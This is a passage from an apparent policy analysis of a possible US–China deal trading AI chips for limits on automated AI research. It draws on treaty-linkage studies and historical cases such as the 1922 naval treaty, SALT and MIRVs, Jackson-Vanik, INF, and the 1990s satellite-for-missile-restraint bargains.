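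The lobbying mechanism might be weaker in a chips-for-safety deal. Japanese carmakers could gain from a trade package while rice farmers bore the cost, but the Chinese AI developers that most want American chips are also the companies that a research trigger would restrict. Beijing would get more wholehearted support from businesses that use a lot of compute but do no frontier research, such as cloud providers and manufacturers.

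### Whether linked treaties last longer

After signing the deal and receiving chips, China would still have to honor the trigger. The broadest evidence on whether linkage helps agreements survive comes from *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006), which followed 304 two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. About half of them also included promises on non-military matters such as trade or territory. In all, 105 alliances ended when a member broke the terms, and 75 ended when the members negotiated a replacement with different obligations. The rest expired as planned, ended when a member lost its independence, continued under a new treaty with the same main obligations, or were still in force.

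Leeds and Savun estimated the risk of each kind of ending over time. At any given point in an alliance's life, linkage to other issues reduced the risk of its ending in a violation by 62%. For example, if an unlinked alliance had a 5% chance of ending in a violation each year, a linked one would have a 1.9% chance. Over ten years, the risk would be about 40% for the unlinked alliance and 17% for the linked one.

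Another of their results is less encouraging for a deal that involves chips. The risk of an early end, through either violation or renegotiation, rose by 88% if either member's share of world power had changed by more than 10% since the alliance began, for example from 20% to 23%. Selling chips is meant to make the buyer more capable, so the chips that persuade China to sign could also help to cause the kind of change that ends agreements. A chip sale would barely affect the power index, however, because the index uses older measures such as military spending and energy use.

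The design of a treaty mattered as well, though not always in the way Leeds and Savun expected:

- Setting a fixed term, or conditions for ending the alliance, raised the rate of renegotiation by 168%. AI developers and evaluators keep revising how they measure research automation, so a treaty with a trigger would probably need regular renegotiation.
- Formal ratification made renegotiation less likely but did not significantly reduce violations.
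- Alliances that required close military coordination in peacetime were more likely to end in a violation. Leeds and Savun have no clear explanation, but suggest that members may have fallen out over the coordination itself. Inspections inside AI laboratories could cause similar quarrels.

Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, studied buffer states, which lie between two countries that are at war or recently were. Other states hesitate to stand by a buffer state because it is so likely to be invaded. Poast found that buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer violations by their allies, fewer attacks by other countries and fewer occupations than buffer states with other alliances.

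The linked promises seem to have affected trade. Long and Leeds (2006), in *Trading for Security*, found that in Europe before the Second World War, allies traded more with each other than non-allies only when their treaty promised economic cooperation.

But trade may cause the alliance's strength as well as being part of its terms. *Trade and Asymmetric Alliances* presents evidence that powerful states form alliances with weaker ones partly to protect existing trade, and that such alliances are less likely to dissolve when the partners trade more. If governments write trade clauses mainly into alliances they already have good reason to keep, those alliances would last longer even if the clauses did nothing.

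### Offers and threats between adversaries

None of these studies concerns a government offering an inducement to its main rival. In *The Trouble with Carrots* (1999), Drezner argues that economic inducements are rarer and weaker between states that expect to come into conflict. The state making the offer worries that its rival will use the benefit against it, or will take the offer as a sign of weakness and demand more. An exchange of favors is also hard to enforce without shared institutions. He therefore expects inducements to be more common between democracies, and China is not a democracy.

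Morrow raised a related problem in a 1992 article on crisis bargaining. A state that offers a concession on a second issue may reveal how badly it wants a deal on the first. If the United States offered chips for a trigger, China might conclude that it was more worried about automated research than it had admitted, and hold out for a larger concession.

Evidence on threats between unfriendly states is somewhat better. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied American efforts to stop other countries from developing nuclear weapons. Sanctions that the United States imposed had a poor record. But after Congress made sanctions a credible threat in the late 1970s, countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start a weapons programme. The threat had already deterred the governments that sanctions would have hurt most, so those that went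 ahead tended to be the least vulnerable or to have misjudged American resolve.

Miller's result has mixed implications for chip controls. The United States already imposed its controls in 2022, so China can no longer avoid them by showing restraint. A threat to cut off compute would be stronger if Chinese developers relied on American chips or data centres, which is one reason to prefer renting compute to selling chips. But a Chinese government that understood this would try to avoid becoming dependent.

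### Whether the payment builds what it should restrain

Nuclear technology offers the closest statistical parallel to chips because governments have long shared it in return for promises of peaceful use. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received this help were more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, particularly if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that by training scientists and supplying equipment, civilian aid makes a weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed, which tempts leaders who feel insecure.

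In 2010, the journal *International Security* published replies from several critics, including Kroenig, whose own research attributes the spread of nuclear weapons to "sensitive" assistance, such as plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, rather than to civilian cooperation in general. The desire for a bomb could also lead to the agreements, since a government that already wants one has good reason to seek civilian nuclear help.

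In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) tested a narrower form of the argument by examining technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects its use. Countries that received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. Aid in fields further from what a bomb requires, such as medicine and agriculture, showed no such link.

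Later work weakened the broader claim. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Such programmes add to a country's technical ability, but they also attract scrutiny and give it more to lose from sanctions. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so a different choice of variables can easily change the results.

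Chips look more like fuel-cycle technology than medical aid in this respect. A hospital's radiation equipment is of little use for making a bomb, whereas a chip that runs a customer-service system can also run an automated researcher. To make chip exports safe, negotiators would have to restrict or observe how the recipient used the chips, not just choose a harmless civilian use. This is easier when the supplier runs the data centre. Miller's later result is somewhat encouraging, since a country that depends on foreign technology can be easier to watch and to punish.

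### From allies to nuclear-armed rivals

The studies with the strongest results mostly cover allies and other partners. Poast counted negotiations between countries that were considering fighting on the same side, and Davis studied American talks with Japan and Europe. Poast argues that if linkage works for buffer states, whose allies have strong reasons to abandon them, it should help in nearly any context. That inference doesn't extend to chips, because between rivals, whatever benefits the recipient also harms the giver. A country that gives trade privileges to a buffer state may regret having to defend it, but has little fear that the buffer state will use the gains to overtake it.

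The figures also don't show what would happen if Washington made an offer now, because past governments chose when to make theirs. The studies overstate the effect of adding trade if governments added it only when talks were close to success, and understate it if governments saved it for talks that were about to fail. Matching can compare negotiations between countries with similar armies and borders, but it cannot account for how eager each government privately was. *Causal Inference without Ignorability* (Mebane and Poast 2013) develops methods for cases where offers are neither random nor fully recorded. Such methods can produce a range of possible effects, which may be too wide to settle the question.

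Secrecy widens the gap in the records for recent diplomacy. Poast could draw on histories written long after the events, with archives open. If American and Chinese officials have privately discussed trading chips for safety commitments without reaching a deal, outsiders may not learn of it for decades. The lack of a published offer is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried, and a count of known offers would miss those most likely to have failed.

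The pace of AI development also makes these studies harder to apply, because a chip agreement could become outdated within a year or two. Leeds and Savun measured changes in power only once a year, and the alliances that had ended by the close of their study had lasted an average of 9.3 years. The alliance negotiations Poast studied all took place by 1945, almost entirely before nuclear weapons existed. Nuclear deterrence makes war a less likely response to a broken promise, but the statistics cannot show whether that would make a chip deal easier to reach or easier to break.

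Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025) modelled the United States and China directly, combining a theory of diplomatic disputes with data on trade between them. They calculate that America's growing dependence on Chinese products and markets raised the cost of disputes, and that reducing trade through tariffs might therefore bring geopolitical benefits. Their simulation relies on assumptions about how governments bargain and cannot test them. It does suggest that dependence would matter to both governments, and that the more China relied on American compute, the more a dispute would cost it and the more reason it would have to keep building its own chips.

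## How linkage and traded advantages fared in arms control

Arms control provides the closest parallels to a chip deal between rivals, because each side had to consider how an agreement would affect the other's strength. Twice in the twentieth century, the United States had to decide whether to give up a military lead before its rivals could match it. It gave up its lead in battleships in 1922, but around 1970 it kept its lead in multiple-warhead missiles. In three other disputes, Washington or Moscow held up one agreement to win concessions on another issue.

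### Battleships

In 1921 the United States had more battleships under construction than any other country. Britain was deep in debt from the First World War, and the Japanese navy already took about a third of its government's budget, so neither could have kept up for long. When Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a naval conference in Washington that November, he offered to stop building and listed by name the ships to cancel or scrap, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The American share was 30 ships totaling about 846,000 tons, half of them unfinished. The encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Conference* puts the proposed total for all the navies at 1.8 million tons.

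In return, Hughes asked for fixed ratios. The treaty of February 1922 limited the American, British and Japanese battleship fleets to a ratio of 5:5:3, according to EBSCO's *Washington Disarmament Conference*. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%, but American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation, so Hughes knew Japan would settle for less. To get the lower figure, the United States and Britain still had to promise not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. This would leave the American fleet without a strong base west of Hawaii and make Japan's smaller navy the strongest in its own waters.

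The American lead was less secure than it looked. According to a U.S. Navy history, voters in 1920 had rejected President Woodrow Wilson's agenda, including a plan for more than 50 additional warships that would have taken the American fleet past Britain's. The next year both houses of Congress voted almost unanimously for naval talks. So Hughes was giving up ships that Congress might never have paid to finish, but Japan had to plan for the possibility that it would. Cancelling them helped Japan more than it hurt the United States, and Tollison and Willett thought this kind of difference made swaps possible. Japanese delegates quoted in The National Interest said they wanted to escape a defence burden that was stifling their industry.

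Hughes also planned for ratification. The American delegation included Henry Cabot Lodge and Oscar Underwood, who led the two parties in the Senate. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 1.

The limits on battleships lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice that it would leave. Well before then, the navies had begun competing in heavy cruisers, because the treaty limited the size of each cruiser but not how many a country could build. Developers could similarly respond to a research trigger by moving their automated work into areas its definition missed.

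### Multiple-warhead missiles

In the late 1960s the United States was about five years ahead of the Soviet Union in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. When both sides have such missiles, a few attacking missiles can destroy a much larger number of warheads still in their silos, so each side has more reason to strike first in a crisis. The American military began flight-testing MIRVs in August 1968, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the two countries opened in November 1969.

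Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted both countries to "stop where we are". The United States would give up MIRVs, the Soviet Union would stop adding to its missile force, and both would give up anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) draws on American archives to show that Smith thought a halt to MIRV tests was the only concession the Soviets might consider adequate in return for halting their missile programme. President Richard Nixon did not let Smith propose the deal.

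Nixon and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, instead made an offer in April 1970 that they expected Moscow to refuse. They had to offer something because the Senate had voted 72 to 6 to suspend deployment of new strategic weapons. Their proposal banned the testing and deployment of MIRVs but not their production, and required on-site inspections. The United States, which had nearly finished testing, could have stockpiled the weapons, while the Soviet Union could never have tested its own. The Soviets responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment but not on testing, with no inspections. This would have let them catch up.

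Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, so a ban on them did not require inspectors. Kissinger's scientific advisers and an official advisory committee under John McCloy both told the White House that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors. But once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from a distance how many warheads its missiles carried. The United States completed its tests in the summer of 1970, and Kieninger concludes that Moscow would then no longer accept a simple ban on flight tests.

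#### Why Washington kept its lead

Kissinger later gave three reasons in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. MIRVs were the only funded strategic offensive programme that could counter the growth of the Soviet missile force. Officials doubted that Soviet missiles would become accurate enough to threaten American silos in the foreseeable future. He also wrote that the Soviets had ignored American hints about discussing a ban.

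Congress's reluctance to spend money, which had made the battleships easier to give up, made MIRVs harder to give up because they were a cheap addition to missiles the United States already had. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, called them the only feasible response to the Soviet build-up given Congress's hostility to military spending, as the arms control analyst Michael Krepon reports in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016).

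The White House also expected the lead to last. In June 1972, after the two countries had signed the first SALT agreements, Kissinger told senators that the United States would stay ahead in warheads throughout the five-year limits on offensive missiles, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. His deputy put the count at about 5,900 American warheads to 3,700 Soviet ones.

Other officials had forecast the danger more accurately. In 1969 Smith's agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put up to eight warheads on each of its largest missiles. Spiers (1970), a State Department official, warned in *Preferred Limitations in SALT* that the United States would move ahead quickly in the early 1970s, but that the Soviets could later exploit a missile with seven times the payload of the American Minuteman.

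By spring 1973, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to deploy MIRVs. Kissinger's memorandum to Nixon, *SALT MIRV Limitations*, set out three possible limits. Nixon chose one under which the United States would keep MIRVs on 350 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union would have none on land, though it could keep its larger total number of missiles. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, flatly rejected this in May. In August, Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The Soviet Union had begun to deploy its own MIRVs by November 1974, when the two sides agreed that each could have up to 1,320 missile launchers with MIRVs.

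Kissinger told reporters that December that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), finds this disingenuous because Kissinger had sent Nixon a memorandum in July 1970 on the threat that Soviet MIRVs would pose to American missiles. *Kissinger the Revisionist*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, similarly complains that Kissinger ignored the Senate when it pressed for the talks to address MIRVs.

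The Soviet gains may have done less military harm than Washington feared. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) notes that American bombers, submarines and surviving land-based missiles could still have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet economy by value. But the perceived vulnerability helped turn American politicians against arms control and strengthened the case for new missiles.

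#### Could the two countries have agreed on a ban?

*Salt I*, an evaluation published several years after the agreements, judges that a MIRV ban was still possible when the talks began. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation, believed that President Lyndon Johnson would have been willing to propose a complete ban on MIRVs and ABM systems in 1968 if the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia had not prevented the talks from starting. The Soviets also wanted tight limits on missile defences, which would have removed a main justification for MIRVs.

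Other evidence suggests that Moscow would have refused a MIRV ban. In the Stimson Center volume *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin report that the Soviet government had approved its own MIRV designs for heavy missiles in 1969. Its negotiators did not raise the subject in the first round of talks. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, regretted the failure to ban MIRVs but doubted that Nixon could have won over the Pentagon and then the Soviets. The American notes in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) attribute the failure to Moscow's counterproposal and omit that the White House had designed its own offer to be rejected.

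A ban on flight tests in 1969 probably had the best chance, since neither country had a proven system and each could have checked the other's compliance from a distance. Nixon never allowed Smith to ask Moscow, so no one can know whether it would have agreed.

Spiers wrote that the Soviets might not accept a ban that prevented them from catching up, which was the main obstacle. They had already rejected an American proposal for a freeze in 1964, when they were far behind, and avoided serious talks in 1967, while they were still building towards parity. This record suggests that China would resist a tight trigger that applied to everyone as soon as an American developer reached it. The Soviet Union could expect to reach parity within a few years, and it agreed to limits once it was close. If automated research increases the American lead, China may never get close enough to parity to find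 a freeze attractive.

### Nixon's linkage

Nixon wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and tried to make arms talks depend on it. In February 1969, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, learned that talks on strategic weapons would have to wait for progress on political issues. He replied that Moscow saw no direct connection between the two. The Soviets supplied weapons to North Vietnam but had limited influence over how it negotiated, so they could not have delivered what Nixon wanted even if they had accepted the link. The talks opened that November without a settlement in Vietnam.

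The linkage also made a MIRV ban less likely. The American military had conducted seven flight tests of land-based MIRV missiles by June 1969 and had scheduled another 21 over the following year. The link to Vietnam and a slow policy review in Washington delayed the talks, and each month of delay brought the end of testing closer. Kieninger also found that Kissinger tried to keep Smith from meeting Dobrynin, partly because a proposal to suspend tests would interfere with the bargaining over Vietnam.

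Three years later, both governments chose to protect the arms agreements from the war. In spring 1972 North Vietnam launched a major offensive, and Nixon repeatedly considered giving up the planned Moscow summit. About two weeks before the visit, he ordered North Vietnamese harbours mined while Soviet ships were anchored there. Aleksandr Bovin, a former adviser to Brezhnev, said in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that some officials in Moscow thought it impossible to receive Nixon, but that Brezhnev and his colleagues decided to go ahead. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the SALT agreements in Moscow that May.

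Kissinger had more success linking limits on two kinds of weapons. According to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, the Soviets formally proposed in December 1970 to limit ABM systems first and offensive missiles later. Kissinger refused, because Moscow's wish to stop the American ABM programme was his main leverage over its missile build-up. In April 1971 Dobrynin accepted that the two sides could discuss offensive limits before completing an ABM agreement. Unlike the war in Vietnam, both subjects were under the Soviet government's control and belonged to the same negotiation.

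The ABM programme was politically weak at home, surviving a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. But according to the Stimson Center volume, Kissinger later told colleagues that having an active ABM programme was the only reason the United States got the first SALT agreement. This view encouraged officials to justify new weapons as bargaining chips. The volume found that the programmes it examined, including the MX and Trident II missiles, were never traded away. Weapons that officials had defended as bargaining chips acquired military uses and supporters.

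### Trade, emigration and Congress

After the Moscow summit, Nixon offered trade as a reward for better relations. Under an October 1972 agreement, the Soviet Union would face the same tariffs as most other US trading partners and repay $722 million of its wartime debts. The president could not lower the tariffs alone, so the bargain depended on Congress.

Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny both the lower tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. Their main concern was the Soviet Union's treatment of Jews who wanted to leave. Under quiet pressure, Moscow had already stopped collecting a heavy exit tax on educated emigrants, and Jewish emigration had risen from about 1,000 in 1970 to nearly 35,000 in 1973.

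In October 1974 Kissinger, by then secretary of state, and Jackson exchanged letters describing expected improvements in Soviet emigration practice. Jackson told reporters he expected at least 60,000 emigrants a year. Eight days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, handed Kissinger a letter denying that Moscow had given any such assurances. Kissinger did not mention the letter when he testified before the Senate Finance Committee in December (*Emigration Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974*, 1974).

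Moscow published the letter on 18 December, two days before Congress passed the trade bill. *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1974) gives a first-hand account of that morning. Kissinger learned of the publication over breakfast and became angry. Dobrynin replied that Congress was also about to cap American government credits to the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years, in a separate bill. After an aide confirmed this by telephone, Kissinger told President Gerald Ford that the administration had neglected the credit bill while concentrating on Jackson's amendment. Dobrynin was writing for his superiors and had reason to make himself look good, but his account fits what followed. Ford signed both bills, and in January 1975 the Soviet government repudiated the trade agreement.

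Each side of the American debate blamed a different bill. JTA's *Jackson Disappointment over Limits of U.S. Funds for Siberian Development* reports that Vanik denied the emigration issue had caused the break, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. But JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due* describes a letter in which more than 100 Soviet Jews also blamed the credit limit. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*, Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion in credits, so the cap allowed less than 1% of that. Congress had made the demand larger and more public while making the reward much smaller, and either change might have been enough to end the deal.

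Jewish emigration fell to about 13,000 in 1975. It later rose when Moscow wanted better trade terms, reaching 213,042 in 1990. The encyclopedia entry treats this rise as evidence that the amendment worked, but the Soviet government was by then relaxing many other restrictions too, so the amendment's effect is hard to isolate.

The condition also remained in force after its purpose was gone. In January 2012, two decades after the Soviet Union dissolved, the law still applied to Russia, although American presidents had waived its effects every year since 1994. The Moscow Times' *Lavrov Says Scrap Law for Cooperation* (2012) reports that Russia threatened to withhold its World Trade Organization commitments from the United States until Congress repealed the law. Congress did so that December, but used the same bill to impose new sanctions on Russian officials for human rights abuses.

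A president could probably ease chip controls without a vote, since they rest mainly on regulations. But Congress could write the controls into law or attach conditions about Taiwan or human rights, and some members already want more control over chip sales. China would therefore have to trust any American promise less, because Congress might change its terms. Hughes avoided this problem by bringing Senate leaders into the negotiations, while Kissinger tried to satisfy Congress with an assurance that Moscow had already rejected.

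### Reykjavik and the untied treaty

The clearest evidence that separating issues can help comes from the 1980s. President Ronald Reagan had started the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which researched defences against nuclear missiles, including defences based in space. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered a package that would halve long-range nuclear weapons and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, both countries would stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for ten years, and the United States would confine its SDI research to laboratories.

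Reagan rejected the laboratory restriction, and the summit ended without an agreement. He saw missile defence as insurance against cheating and had promised the American public he would pursue it. He also offered to share the technology once it worked. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share machinery for dairies. Years of Western export controls had made the offer hard to believe. Beijing could respond the same way to an American promise of future chips.

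Over the following months, Gorbachev's advisers questioned whether limiting SDI was worth holding up other arms agreements. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, argued publicly that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, recommended in a memorandum of 25 February 1987 that Moscow break up the package. Three days later, Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately.

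Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It eliminated 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. Gorbachev, who wanted an agreement, also accepted on-site inspections, including a permanent American presence outside a missile factory. These were much more intrusive than the inspections in Nixon's MIRV proposal seventeen years earlier, which Nixon had demanded because he was sure Moscow would refuse them.

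Separating the missile treaty from SDI worked because Moscow wanted the treaty even without limits on SDI. It removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in minutes. Gorbachev had also come to see SDI as less of a threat than he had feared, so he gave up little by dropping the condition. SDI mattered more to the balance in long-range weapons, and Moscow kept tying limits on those weapons to limits on SDI until 1989. The two countries signed a treaty on long-range weapons in 1991. The United States never deployed the space-based defences that Reagan had refused to trade.

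If China valued some limit on automated research for its own sake, tying that limit to chips could delay an agreement that China would have accepted without them. But China would have no such reason to want a tight trigger that mainly restrained it. The INF case therefore supports negotiating measures that both governments already want, such as reporting serious accidents, separately from chips more than it supports asking China for a tight trigger without offering anything in return.

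### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

The battleships and the ABM system were easier to trade because Congress might have stopped funding them. Funding for the American lead in compute is more secure because private companies pay for most of the chips and data centres. A president who expects that investment to continue is in a position more like Nixon's than Hughes's and has less reason to give up the advantage early. If American officials came to believe that China would soon make competitive chips itself, they would have more reason to trade while their own chips were still valuable. But China would then have less reason to make concessions to get them.

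Domestic interests would also be different. American shipyards lost orders when Hughes cancelled the battleships, but American chipmakers would earn money from sales to China with or without a limit on research.

The largest difference is that selling chips would directly increase China's capabilities. Scrapping an American battleship did not give Japan another one, and a MIRV ban would not have required the United States to hand over its designs. A lead in compute may also help a country extend that lead, whereas owning MIRVs did little to help engineers invent the next missile. An American government could therefore reasonably refuse to sell chips even if it thought Nixon should have banned MIRVs.

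Verification would also be harder. Naval attachés could count battleships, which took years to build, and satellites could observe missile tests. Automated research takes place inside data centres that also do ordinary commercial work, and progress in AI could make a definition obsolete before inspectors had agreed how to apply it. The MIRV case suggests that governments should agree on what observable evidence to use before the capability is widespread, but AI research has no obvious equivalent of a flight test.

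Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the two superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. The United States and China might similarly want to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from smaller states and private groups. That shared interest would favour joint limits on who could develop the most advanced systems, but it would not settle how many chips China should receive.

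## Cases in which technology was offered in return for restraint

In several past bargains, one government supplied technology, or lifted a ban on it, in return for another's restraint. The case most like a chips-for-safety deal is the bargaining between the United States and China from 1991 to 2001 over China's missile exports. It involved the same two governments, export licences for advanced technology, and Chinese promises that Washington could check only through intelligence.

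### Satellites for missile restraint

In 1988 the Reagan administration decided to let American companies launch satellites on Chinese rockets. China earned the launch fees, and American satellite makers could offer their customers another launch option. After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, Congress suspended satellite exports for these launches but let the president waive the ban case by case. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton issued 13 waivers, according to *China*, a Congressional Research Service chronology (Kan 2003).

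A separate set of sanctions concerned missiles. In 1987 the United States and its allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, voluntary guidelines that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Complete missiles of this kind fall into Category I, and most parts and equipment into Category II. American law requires sanctions on foreign companies that trade in either, with heavier penalties for Category I. China did not belong to the regime.

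In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush declared sanctions on China for transferring technology for the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile, to Pakistan. From June the sanctions blocked exports to China of missile technology, satellites for launch on Chinese rockets, and fast computers that could help with missile tests. In November, after a visit by the American secretary of state, China's foreign ministry said that China "intends to abide" by the Missile Technology Control Regime. On 22 February 1992 it went further and said China would follow the regime's guidelines once the United States lifted the sanctions. The United States waived them on 23 March.

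China kept its promise for about eight months. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, later told senators that China had delivered 34 complete M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992. Kan notes that the transfer may have been retaliation for Bush's decision that September to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan. In 1982 the United States had told China that it intended to gradually reduce arms sales to Taiwan, so Chinese leaders could think the United States had broken its word first.

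#### Sanctions that hurt the exporters

On 24 August 1993, the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions on 11 Chinese defence companies for shipping equipment for M-11 missiles, though not whole missiles. Two days later, the American aerospace industry called for weaker sanctions. Norman Augustine, the chairman of the satellite maker Martin Marietta, wrote to the vice president that the sanctions made American companies look like unreliable suppliers. The State Department argued that the sanctions covered all satellites, while the Commerce Department argued that they covered none. In November, Clinton approved a compromise that would allow two satellites to be exported and hold back five.

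In January 1994 the Clinton administration exempted commercial communications satellites from its missile sanctions on China. China made no new promises until nine months later, so Washington had already given up much of what the Chinese launch industry wanted before the final talks. American chipmakers would also have an interest in weak enforcement, because they would lose sales if China broke the agreement.

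The joint statement of 4 October 1994 was more exact than the promise of 1992. China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so a seller could claim a range under 300 kilometres by quoting the figure for a heavier warhead. The word "inherently" ruled out this claim, and American officials meant the wording to cover the M-11. The United States waived the 1993 sanctions on 1 November.

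#### What the promise covered

Over the next six years, the two governments disagreed about what China had accepted, as did American officials among themselves. The regime consists of guidelines, which set a common export policy, and an annex, which lists the items the policy covers. In 1996 the State Department described China's commitment as consistent with both. But according to a September 2000 Senate committee report cited in Kan (2003), *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, the department had told Congress that China accepted only the guidelines, which would mean China had not agreed on which items the policy covered.

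The 1994 statement also didn't cover factories. American intelligence reportedly concluded that China had given Pakistan blueprints and equipment for a missile plant, and construction allegedly began in 1995. Analysts disagreed about whether the plant would make entire copies of the M-11 or only major components. The Pentagon confirmed in 1997 that Pakistan had a plant for producing missiles with a range of 300 kilometres. So China could help a customer acquire missiles without exporting any, much as navies got around the 1922 limits on battleships by building cruisers.

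The 1994 promise may have worked better for complete missiles, since the M-11 deliveries that Kan describes date from 1992. The updated *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2015) describes a trend from hardware to ambiguous technical help. This trend may reflect restraint, but technical help is also harder to detect.

The US government had its own reasons not to examine too closely whether China had shipped complete missiles. A finding that it had would have required Category I sanctions, which deny licences for everything on the US Munitions List. Congress moved satellites back onto that list in March 1999, so the sanctions would have stopped satellite exports too. On 9 September 1999 the intelligence agencies publicly confirmed that Pakistan had M-11 missiles from China. Five days later the State Department said it needed a "high standard of evidence"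 and had not decided whether Category I sanctions applied.

Critics in Congress accused the administration of rewriting reports and failing to schedule the meetings where officials would have had to decide. The administration finally made the finding on 21 November 2000 and announced the same day that it would waive the penalties. An automatic penalty can therefore weaken enforcement if officials who think it too severe avoid making the finding that triggers it. This is another argument for smaller penalties, such as partly suspending remote access.

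#### What China learned from the launches

The satellites gave China limited technology at first, because many belonged to foreign customers and left China's possession at launch. The larger concern was advice on how to make the rockets work, since China's Long March rockets share their design with its long-range missiles. In a CIA comparison of 11 categories of technology, six were the same for both, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

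In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket exploded and destroyed a satellite built by the American company Loral. Insurers wanted someone outside China to confirm that the Chinese had found the fault, so a Loral engineer led a review committee from several satellite companies. Loral later admitted that the committee had given its report to the Chinese before consulting the State Department. A classified Pentagon study reportedly concluded in 1997 that Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, had made China's nuclear missiles significantly more reliable. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought the transfers had improved the missiles "only incrementally".

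After launch failures in 1992, 1995 and 1996, China reported 28 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and May 2003. China was also improving its own quality control, so that record alone cannot show how much the American advice helped. The Justice Department declined to bring charges, but Loral, Lockheed Martin, Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to civil settlements totaling $65 million.

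The United States had signed agreements with China to safeguard satellite technology, yet the most damaging disclosures came from engineers helping a customer after an accident. Chip suppliers also help customers connect thousands of chips and keep them running. If a deal limited only the number of chips, that help could add to China's capability without counting against the limit.

#### The deal of November 2000

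In March 1998 an official at the National Security Council proposed a larger package. The United States would support Chinese membership of the missile regime, issue a blanket waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions for satellites, and let China launch more of them. In return China would cooperate on missile exports. At a summit that June, China declined to join the regime and said it was "actively studying" whether to do so.

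The State Department stopped processing satellite licences in February 2000. On 21 November, China said it had "no intention" of helping any country in any way to develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and promised to publish a comprehensive list of controlled exports. In exchange, Washington agreed to resume processing licences and not to pursue sanctions for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, according to *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000).

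Each side had promised less than the other wanted. China had stated only an intention, though a few months later the US State Department's *U.S.-China Missile Agreement Implementation* described this as an arrangement that "commits China". The United States had agreed to process applications, but not to approve any.

The Washington Times reported in August 2001 that a Chinese company had sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components early that year. On 1 September the Bush administration announced sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for selling missile parts to Pakistan. Wagner's *Washington to Sanction China, Pakistan for Missile Cooperation* reports that Washington considered the sale a violation of the November pledge. The sanctions applied to one company, but because the law defined responsibility broadly, they effectively stopped satellite exports to China.

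The Congressional Research Service (2002) cites Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, as saying China insisted that the deal did not cover contracts signed before November 2000. The statement of November 2000 had not mentioned existing contracts. China also had a complaint, because Washington had not approved any satellites for launch since the deal, as Arms Control Today (2001) reported. A treaty on automated research would face the same question of whether its limits covered projects already under way.

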